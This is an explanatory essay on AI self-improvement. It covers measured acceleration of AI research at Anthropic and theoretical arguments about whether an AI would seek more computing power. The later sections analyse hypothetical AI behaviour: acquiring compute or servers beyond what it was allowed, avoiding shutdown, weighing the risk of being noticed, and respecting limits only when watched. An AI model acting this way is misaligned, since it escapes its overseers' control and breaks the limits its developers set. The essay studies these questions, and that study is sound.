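François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion was implausible. He pointed out that no human brain has ever designed a mind more capable than itself. People have made progress on AI only as a civilisation, with libraries, universities and machines that took generations to build, so he saw no reason to think one clever machine could make that progress alone.

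Chollet also thought we can already observe self-improving systems, such as science. It produces instruments and methods that help scientists do more science, and the number of scientists has grown exponentially. But he judged that scientific progress had been roughly linear, because each field gets harder as it advances and new bottlenecks keep appearing. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* makes a similar argument from evolution, which improved the mechanisms that drive it, such as mutation rates, without accelerating out of control.

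Chollet's first argument is weaker now than it was in 2017. Thousands of copies of a model working in an AI company, with access to the company's computers and most of what people have published, are more like a small civilisation than a single brain.

His argument from science is harder to answer. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But the loop in the simple model is so strong because doubling software efficiency can double an AI workforce as soon as the company installs the new software, and scientific discoveries haven't multiplied the number of scientists in this way. When knowledge did increase the number of people, growth sped up. Ord cites work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the human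 population grew faster as it became larger, which is what we would expect if more people had more ideas and better ideas made it possible to feed more people. That loop weakened in the twentieth century, when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer.

### Is human level a tipping point?

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, objects to the idea that something special happens when AI reaches human level. Human intelligence is one part of a spectrum that also includes cockroaches and mice, and people who predict a sudden take-off rarely say whether AI must match an average person or the smartest person who ever lived. Some reply that humans are special because only we can design new intelligence. Walsh answers that this reply assumes the very point in dispute, that we are smart enough to build a machine that could start the take-off.

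He is right that human level in general has no special importance. In the models above, the change comes when AI can do AI research as well as people at the same price or less. AI might reach that point while it is still bad at other tasks, such as planning a wedding. It could also match most people at most things and still be too poor a researcher, or too expensive, to reach it. But if human level isn't special, there is also no reason to expect progress to stop there.

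Walsh's favourite objection is that being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at it. The speech recognition programs of his time had improved enormously, but people had to improve the learning methods behind them. This is no longer true of the best systems. According to Hindustan Times, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a faster way to multiply matrices in 2025, which sped up the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%. This is a very small start, but an AI did improve the way its developers build AI.

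He also points out that a system could improve itself forever and still gain only a limited amount of intelligence. If its first improvement adds half of its original intelligence and each later one adds half as much as the last, its intelligence will never quite double. According to a post on Princeton CITP's blog, it is very plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns like those in chess. If a machine's rate of improvement rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence will grow only slightly faster than linearly.

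Both examples depend on how intelligence is measured, which is a problem because the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. A chess program that gains 50 rating points a year improves linearly by its rating, but exponentially by the ratio of its game points to a fixed opponent's. Walsh himself makes the same point about claims of exponential growth. Davidson and Houlden avoid the problem by measuring efficiency in compute, but Ord replies that this describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in its intelligence. He regards it as a lower limit, because an AI company could also use the research to make its systems more intelligent.

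Walsh still predicted in 2016 that AI would surpass humans within 30 or 40 years. He thought this would probably happen because people had painstakingly programmed much of the AI themselves.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for progress to keep speeding up without companies adding more people or chips, each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to raise research effort by at least 15%.

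They get this figure by multiplying three numbers, whose product has to exceed 1:

- The first is the return to research, which is close to the $r$ of the simple model. Software efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year, so they set it at 1.
- The second is the gain on the index from better software. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points, or 6.5 points for each unit of its natural logarithm.
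- The third is the extra research effort from each point, which is the number they need to find. It has to be more than $1/6.5$, or about 0.15.

At that rate, the 4.5 points gained from one doubling of efficiency would also double the amount of research. With a return of 1, the next doubling of efficiency needs twice as much research, so it would take as long as the last one and progress would hold steady. With a higher return, progress would speed up.

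For the actual value, they compare two of Anthropic's models that are 16 index points apart. When the earlier one came out in February 2025, AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Engineers at Anthropic later estimated that it made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that comes to

$$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 9\% \text{ per point}.$$

On these numbers, each doubling of efficiency would increase research effort by about half instead of doubling it. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, and they consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. They also think the benefit of each point is probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

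The 15% threshold is uncertain too. The paper also lists an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. Using that estimate and changing nothing else raises the return to research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which would put the loop just above the threshold. In their note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

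A loop could also sustain itself without improving AI at everything. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is most likely in work that is easy to check, such as programming, mathematics and parts of AI research. AI might then keep raising its benchmark scores while improving much more slowly at running a hospital. They add that such a system might still discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would also help it run a hospital.

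Naam is more sceptical. He estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to eventually improve itself without people, but thinks it will still face diminishing returns and that runaway improvement would need a major conceptual breakthrough.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop would only have to be about 1.8 times stronger. Much of the gap between the two estimates could come from how much AI really helps researchers. In their formula, a shortfall of five to ten times would mean AI had made research about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points, instead of four times. Both estimates date from September 2026 and rest on the limited data that AI companies had published by then.

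## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

In November 2026, METR published a study that used data from inside Anthropic, which earlier estimates had lacked. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason. Other figures from the company are much larger. Kwa (2026) cites Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code a day into the company's shared software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Staff have also said that AI makes them 12 times as productive. These figures could all be right, because they measure different things.

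### From lines of code to better models

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest thing to measure, but it doesn't show how much faster anyone works. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. That could be because staff write as much code as they used to and the company produces more than five times as much in total, or because the total hasn't changed and staff write less than a fifth as much as before, perhaps spending the time they save checking Claude's work.

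Much faster coding may raise a researcher's productivity only a little. If coding takes 30% of a researcher's time, as in the earlier example of a ten-week project, and becomes eight times as fast, the researcher gets only 1.36 times as much done.

The company's research output rises by less than that, because someone still has to test the ideas on computers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

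$$L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45},$$

where $L$ is research labour and $C$ is the compute available for research. With $C$ unchanged, 1.36 times as much labour gives 1.18 times as much progress.

Better software is also only part of why models improve. At the growth rates Genewein and colleagues give, it adds about 1.6 doublings of effective compute a year, while cheaper chips and higher spending add about 1.9. Speeding up only the software part by 18% therefore raises the total growth rate by about 8%.

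| Quantity | Increase in this example |
| --- | --- |
| Speed of writing code | 8 times |
| One researcher's output | 1.36 times |
| Software progress | 1.18 times |
| Growth in effective compute | 1.08 times |

The result is very different if AI helps with the whole job. On the same assumptions, if researchers got 12 times as much done, software would improve 3.9 times as fast and effective compute would grow 2.3 times as fast. For effective compute to grow twice as fast, researchers would need to be about eight times as productive. So METR's estimate doesn't contradict what Anthropic's staff say about themselves.

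Kwa, who works at METR, thinks coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. His estimate is higher than the one in the table partly because people change how they work when code becomes quick and easy to produce. A researcher might test ten ideas instead of spending a day deciding which one to test. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

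A simple way to allow for this is to make output proportional to the cube root of the amount of code, so that eight times as much code doubles output. But Kwa assumes that each line is as good and as concise as the code people wrote before 2025, and AI may write longer code for the same job. He notes that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

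### Feeling faster

Most figures for personal productivity come from asking people, and a trial that METR ran in spring 2025 gives good reason to be careful with their answers. As Second Thoughts' *AI Coding Tools Can Actually Reduce Productivity* describes, sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, most of them an hour or two long. The developers estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on it.

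The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but they believed it had made them 20% more productive.

That result is out of date as a measure of AI tools. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data suggesting that AI now speeds developers up, although the original method had become unreliable. The method requires developers to do some tasks without AI, and those who gain most from AI have the most reason to refuse.

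We have little evidence that people have become better at judging their own speed. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR suspects that the highest answers are exaggerated.

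Surveys inside AI companies have had further problems. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of only 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). In its original review, METR (2026) also criticised the survey's wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed with Anthropic that the model in question was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but METR based this conclusion on other evidence.

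The figure of 12 times comes from informal Slack polls in which staff used emoji to rate Anthropic's most capable internal model in October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the figure was double what staff had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

If Anthropic's staff overestimated AI's help by the same proportion as the developers in 2025, their figure of 12 times would fall to about eight, which is what the formula above requires for a doubling. But we have no particular reason to think the error stayed the same size, and an emoji poll may attract the most enthusiastic people.

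### Work that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it.

This is a rapid change, but the share of work that AI leads doesn't measure speed either. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the company would work only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since people also use Claude for the work they lead, or smaller if Claude leads mostly routine work that nobody was waiting for.

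OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Naam reads OpenAI's results on its real research tasks as roughly flat.

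An agent that needs help halfway through a task can still save a researcher most of a day. But a company can't leave 10,000 copies of the agent working overnight, because it doesn't have enough researchers to answer their questions. These results are compatible with a large gain from AI assistance, but they are evidence against AI already being able to run research projects alone.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

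METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how fast Anthropic's models are improving. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

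The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released, three of which had finished training between July and October. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try them itself, Brinsa reports, but it could find out when each one became available to most employees. That let METR place them on the same timeline as public models.

METR mainly measured progress using Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. It estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had therefore made about as much benchmark progress in a year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025, according to the report as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

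METR also considered the interviews and the internal data. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

An acceleration of this size is surprising because improvements tend to get harder to find and past progress depended heavily on growing compute. Other inputs would have had to grow very quickly to double the pace. Greenblatt, now a METR researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. After the study came out, Greenblatt wrote that he had been "seriously wrong".

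METR looked for bottlenecks that might soon stop the acceleration, and saw no evidence that a shortage of new algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would be a significant one in the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

The researchers told METR that AI was speeding up their work mainly by assisting them. Bot Mutiny summarises the finding as showing that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Some researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might do so soon.

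### A ratio with an uncertain baseline

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa points out that it doesn't account for the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic made about 13 months of progress at its earlier pace in the past year, while 2.9 would mean almost three years' worth.

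The earlier rate may also be a poor baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's index score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, an acceleration of 1.9 times. If the earlier period was unusually slow and the normal rate was 14 points, the acceleration is only about 1.4 times.

METR did get 1.4 when it included models from all developers. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress. Another is that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

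Epoch AI's public index shows no recent doubling in the pace of AI progress. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. If AI research had doubled in speed everywhere, we would expect a steeper rise.

The difference is probably partly because companies keep some of their best models to themselves. Mowshowitz says the public models alone could suggest that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace, but that the unreleased models make this hard to believe. But secrecy doesn't explain the whole difference. If companies always released models six months late, an acceleration that began in October 2025 would have appeared in the public scores from about April 2026. The delay would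 have to keep growing to hide the acceleration for longer.

Anthropic could also have sped up by catching up with its competitors, without advancing the frontier much. In that case, its doubling would be weaker evidence about AI research in general.

Benchmarks are becoming less useful for measuring how much AI has sped up AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's study of public models, concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Scores on many of Anthropic's benchmarks are close to the maximum too.

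They also consist mostly of tasks that a computer can easily check. A doubling on such tasks doesn't imply that Claude is getting better at choosing research directions twice as fast. METR gives this as one reason it might be overestimating the acceleration, according to a translation of its summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. But METR also notes that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

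Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 may be an example. Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5, about a month of progress, although Anthropic found it noticeably better for internal use. He suspects the company did not train Model 2 in many of the general skills that benchmarks test, because it never planned to release the model.

### AI, hiring or more computers?

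METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 was due to AI. It thought other factors had probably contributed a lot when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, although bigger training runs had looked like a good explanation earlier in the year. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was about five times larger. He considered this one of the likelier reasons for the sudden improvement, and thought it less likely that AI had made Anthropic's researchers three times as fast.

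Tadepalli argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy more research compute, which is used to test ideas rather than to train a finished model. In the formula he uses, doubling both labour and research compute doubles the pace of software progress. Doubling labour alone would raise the pace by 46%, less than half of that increase. He likewise concludes that AI accounts for less than 50% of Anthropic's acceleration.

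If Anthropic bought the extra computers because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, then AI is also partly responsible for the half of the acceleration credited to those computers. We could put AI's share at 46%, counting only what AI did by itself, or at 80%, counting all the acceleration that would not have happened without it.

The distinction still matters for policy. If the acceleration depends on extra research compute, a government could slow it by limiting that compute, and Tadepalli thinks his argument supports such limits. They would achieve much less if AI labour were enough by itself.

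### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of the bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Readers can follow the outline of the benchmark analysis, but can't check the reasoning behind the 80% figure or judge whether METR was right about the bottlenecks.

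Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

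The defence is reasonable for a specific training method but less convincing for a general finding, such as how much compute limits progress. METR said that most of what Anthropic removed was "very high-level", according to HeadTopics' *Why a new report on Anthropic automating AI development is alarming researchers*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, called it "pretty rich" for Anthropic to worry about others going faster when it was not slowing down much itself.

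The study had other limits. Anthropic refused a few of METR's requests for data. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

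Not all of these problems push the estimate up. Anthropic made the acceleration look smaller in public than in private. The public version of its August risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from other figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

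METR said Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

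### When AI might do the research itself

A doubling with people still in charge is very different from AI that does the research without them. Forecasts of when that will happen depend heavily on how forecasters extend a short trend. For example, if the February share of work led by Claude is taken as exactly 1%, a straight line through Anthropic's February and August figures reaches 90% in late 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches it in early 2027. Neither projection accounts for the possibility that the last tasks will be the hardest to automate.

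In an extrapolation that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation of METR's findings gives less than a year. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* places a key breakthrough towards self-improvement in early 2027, and Mowshowitz considers the acceleration at Anthropic several months ahead of that timeline. That doesn't guarantee an early breakthrough, because the scenario could be right about how much AI helps researchers in 2026 but wrong about when it can replace them.

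The companies could also choose to go more slowly. The AI Futures Project's forecast of 10 November 2026 is conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed.

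Alan Chan of GovAI, a policy research centre, told reporters that METR's findings should make sceptics reconsider whether AI is speeding up its own development. Sceptics can accept that AI is doing so and still doubt, as Naam does, that this will soon lead to runaway acceleration. If Tadepalli is right about the role of research compute, another doubling of labour would double the pace again only if the number of computers for experiments also doubled.

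## Why an AI might not seek more computing power

AI companies buy more computers partly to speed up their research. An AI might also try to get more computing power for itself, without anyone asking it to. Computing power would then be an instrumental goal, something an agent seeks because it helps achieve another goal, as people seek money to buy a house.

The arguments require only that an AI act as if it had goals, not that it have feelings. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, allows that words like "want" and "fear" may be metaphors when applied to an AI.

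### The case that it would

1. An AI has a goal and chooses the actions it expects to achieve it.
2. More compute would let it plan better or get more done, which would help with almost any goal.
3. A sufficiently intelligent AI would notice this.
4. So it would try to get more compute.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) gave an early version of this argument. He said that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His list includes drives to improve themselves, avoid harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

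In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) develops the idea but finds the word "drive" misleading. Most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Similarly, an AI could pursue compute because its plan requires it, without having any urge for it.

People often seek wealth for status, which an AI might not care about. Bostrom still calls it "entirely unwarranted" to assume that a superintelligence without rivals would be content with enough compute to run its own mind, because it could use more compute to think faster and for longer, and other resources to build backups and defences. Even if it only cared about its home planet, it could use computers elsewhere to work out better ways of using what is on that planet.

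Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined an AI that turns the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The second step of the argument is hard to dispute in a case like this, since a longer search improves the chance of finding a proof. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an exception, an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, but such exceptions are rare. The fourth step is weaker, because it ignores what the AI might lose by trying to get more computing power.

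### A theorem about keeping options open

Some critics think that people who worry about power-seeking AI are projecting human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) reply in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* with a mathematical proof that doesn't assume such instincts.

A small decision tree shows the main idea. Suppose an agent can go left to ending A, where it must stay, or right to a junction where it can choose between endings B and C. It cares only about where it ends up. If the endings are worth 1, 2 and 3 points in some order, there are six possible sets of goals:

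| Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Best first move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |

Going right is best in four cases out of six. Swapping the values of A and B turns any set of goals that favours left into one that favours right. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if the options on the right include a copy of those on the left and some others, going right is optimal for most goals, where we judge "most" by counting all the ways of reassigning the values.

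They define power as how well an agent could do from its present position, averaged over many possible goals:

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward for being in position $s$, and $V^*_R(s)$ is the most total reward that an agent with goal $R$ can expect from there on. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. The fraction converts the total into an average per step. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, ending A has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get A's reward, which averages 1/2. The junction has a power of 2/3, because the agent can choose the larger of two such numbers, which averages 2/3.

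Turner and colleagues treat shutdown as a state the agent can't leave. Suppose that in the video game Pac-Man, a ghost will kill the player if it goes left, while other directions keep thousands of different futures open. An agent that weighs all future time equally would avoid going left under most reward functions, even though few of those functions resemble the game's real scoring.

This applies to compute if a bigger computer lets the agent do everything it could do before and more. Getting the computer is then like going right, as long as the agent gives up nothing and takes no risk to get it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents that care about the distant future will gather resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove that AI systems will do so.

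The theorem also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If it cares only about the next step, it compares the value of A with the value of the junction itself. With random rewards, it is then equally likely to go either way.

### Would most goals be the goals of a real AI?

The theorem gives every possible set of goals equal weight, but developers don't choose goals at random. If a company successfully trains an assistant to prefer ending A, such as finishing a report and stopping, it doesn't matter that four of the six possible sets of goals favour going right. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that such theorems fall well short of showing that real AI systems would seek power. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good goals and that trained systems are rarely optimal, but they expect their main conclusions to hold more widely.

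Another objection, from J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he values his time more than the money. An AI whose only goal is to bring you milk as soon as possible would fail at that goal if it stopped to improve its own mind first.

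Gallow then asks what we could predict about an AI if we knew nothing about its desires and treated them as randomly chosen. He proves that in a one-off choice between two actions, the AI is equally likely to prefer either. For instance, an AI that calculates digits of π might take over more computers to calculate faster, or it might prefer not to interrupt the calculation to do so.

He does find three weak biases:

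- The AI is somewhat more likely to choose actions with predictable results. Random desires can strongly favour a single certain outcome, while the good and bad possibilities of an uncertain action tend to cancel out. In one of his examples with three options, the chances are 38%, 33% and 29%. This may count against self-improvement, because an AI can't easily predict what it would do with a better mind.
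- It is more likely to keep its present desires than to change them in many decisions.
- It is more likely to choose actions that give it more choices later.

The last bias is much like the theorem, since the best of several options usually beats a single option. But Gallow denies that this bias amounts to a drive for survival or resources. Suppose an AI can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying and the same choice again if it survives. An AI with random desires will probably play, because that path contains more choices.

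Gallow's result about one-off decisions has little relevance to compute, because an AI would get compute to use in later decisions. The bias towards having more choices is more relevant, and compute usually provides them. But this bias only makes some actions more likely than others. Gallow compares it to asking someone for a number between one and a billion. People are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they aren't likely to say either. To predict what a trained AI would do, we need to know something about its goals and what it risks by pursuing compute.

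### Goals that an AI can nearly achieve already

A bounded goal is one that an agent can fully or almost fully achieve with limited resources, such as booking a flight to Madrid for under £200. Earning as much money as possible is not bounded, because there is always more to earn.

Suppose an AI has a probability $p$ of achieving its goal, and more compute would raise this to $p'$. There is also a risk $q$ that people will notice the attempt and shut the AI down, so that it fails. Trying for more compute is worthwhile only if

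$$(1-q)\,p' > p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q < 1 - \frac{p}{p'}.$$

| Chance of success now | Chance with more compute | The same, allowing for a 2% risk of shutdown | Largest risk worth taking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 90% | 88.2% | 44% |
| 90% | 95% | 93.1% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 97.5% | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 99.95% | 98.0% | 0.05% |

If an AI already has a 99% chance of success, trying to get more compute would lower that chance to 97.5% even if the attempt carried only a 2% risk, so the AI has reason not to try. If its chance were 50%, the same attempt would raise it to 88%, and it should try.

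A bounded goal therefore restrains an AI only if the AI is almost certain to achieve it with the compute it has. Curing one disease is a bounded goal, but an AI that expected a 50% chance of failing would have a strong reason to get more compute. Getting more compute must also carry a real risk. If nobody monitors the company's servers, or if the AI can ask for more compute and get it, $q$ may be close to zero.

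Bostrom replies that even an AI with an easy goal could find a use for more resources. An AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips could, after making them, keep checking that there really are 32 and that they meet the specification. Suppose it is 99.9% sure of success and each check halves its remaining doubt. The first check adds 0.05 percentage points of certainty, the second 0.025 and the third 0.0125, and the gains keep shrinking without ever reaching zero.

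The risk of shutdown wouldn't necessarily stop this AI, because the paperclips would still exist after people switched it off. It has less to lose than an AI that is still working towards its goal, so the restraint described in the table might disappear once the paperclips are made.

But Bostrom's reply only works if the AI doesn't care about anything that checking uses up. Suppose the AI also cares a little about saving electricity, and treats using the electricity for one check as being as bad as losing 0.01 points of certainty. It would stop after three checks, because a fourth would add only about 0.006 points. Developers could therefore prevent endless checking with a small penalty for using resources, provided the AI learned to care about the penalty.

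### When more compute is worth less than it costs

Bostrom uses the sea squirt as an example of an agent that stops needing some of its intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. An AI with access to a reliable expert might not need much intelligence either. For instance, a language model that can run a chess program gains little by using more compute to work out chess moves itself.

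Even when compute is useful, each extra amount usually helps less than the one before. Suppose a customer pays an AI £1,000 for a correct answer. The AI fails 32% of the time with £10 of compute, and each doubling of compute halves the failure rate.

| Spending on compute | Extra cost | Extra expected payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £10 to £20 | £10 | £160 |
| £20 to £40 | £20 | £80 |
| £40 to £80 | £40 | £40 |
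| £80 to £160 | £80 | £20 |

A profit-maximising AI would stop at £40 or £80, even though more compute would make its answer slightly more reliable.

Bostrom accepts that returns may diminish steeply but expects resources to become cheaper as technology improves. If compute became ten times cheaper in this example, the AI would buy four doublings instead of two or three, which is up to four times as much compute but still a limited amount. Only an AI that could get more at almost no cost would have a reason to keep adding compute indefinitely. Bostrom describes such a case, in which spacecraft build copies of themselves and spread across the universe, and the cost of launching the first one could cover all the rest.

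Gallow is suspicious of arguments that assume an action will have only small downsides for an AI. A downside is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't know what the downsides are for an AI without knowing what it wants. A few minutes' delay would matter little to an AI that plans to colonise galaxies but a lot to one that wants to deliver milk quickly.

Diminishing returns also matter less when an AI has many separate tasks. Thinking about one proof for twice as long may hardly improve it, but twice as many copies of an AI translator can translate twice as many books. An AI with the goal of translating every book ever written would therefore want a great deal of compute before additional compute became less useful to it.

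### Short tasks and permission

An AI has little reason to seek more compute if its task is too short for the extra compute to save time. Suppose an AI has to stop work for ten hours to get access to a second server, which then doubles its speed. A task that takes $W$ hours on one server would take $10 + W/2$ hours with the second, so the second server saves time only if $W$ is more than 20. Most tasks people give to language models are much shorter.

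This restraint is getting weaker as developers build systems for longer projects. The Claude model that formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem worked for 30 hours. In this example, a second server would have cut that to 25 hours, including the ten spent arranging access. Arranging access can take far less time. If an AI could rent a server in one minute, it would save time on any task longer than two minutes. Developers could keep tasks short for safety, but customers want AI that can finish long projects.

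An AI's goal could also include staying within what people permit. If someone asks it to reduce forecasting errors using only the servers they have provided, taking other servers would be a failure, however much it reduced the errors. Such an AI might still ask for more compute, but it would accept a refusal. This seems the most useful of the reasons against seeking compute, because it applies even when the task is hard or long.

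It is hard to make sure an AI has learned this goal. Training rewards behaviour, and an AI can learn a different goal that produces the same behaviour during training. Salib describes an AI that developers trained to open chests with keys. There were always more chests than keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the developers put the AI in a place with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

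Similarly, an AI that learns to respect limits only where people are watching might not respect them elsewhere. The chest example also shows how an AI might gather resources for no good reason. The AI had no use for more keys but kept collecting them out of habit. The arguments from bounded goals and diminishing returns apply only to an AI that weighs benefits against drawbacks, so they don't rule out such a habit.

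### A stronger AI might want something else

Many people fear that AI will become more capable than humans and pursue different goals. Salib argues that an AI should have the same fear about any stronger AI that it builds:

1. A stronger AI with different goals could prevent a weaker one from achieving its own.
2. An AI can't easily ensure that a successor will share its goals.
3. An AI that is clever enough to build a better AI is probably clever enough to see this.
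4. So it would avoid building one until it had solved the problem.

Salib explains that the second step might hold even if an AI gives its successor a copy of its own goal. If the AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible itself, a successor with an exact copy of that goal would also want to make them itself. The two would compete for the same metal, and the successor would be better at getting it.

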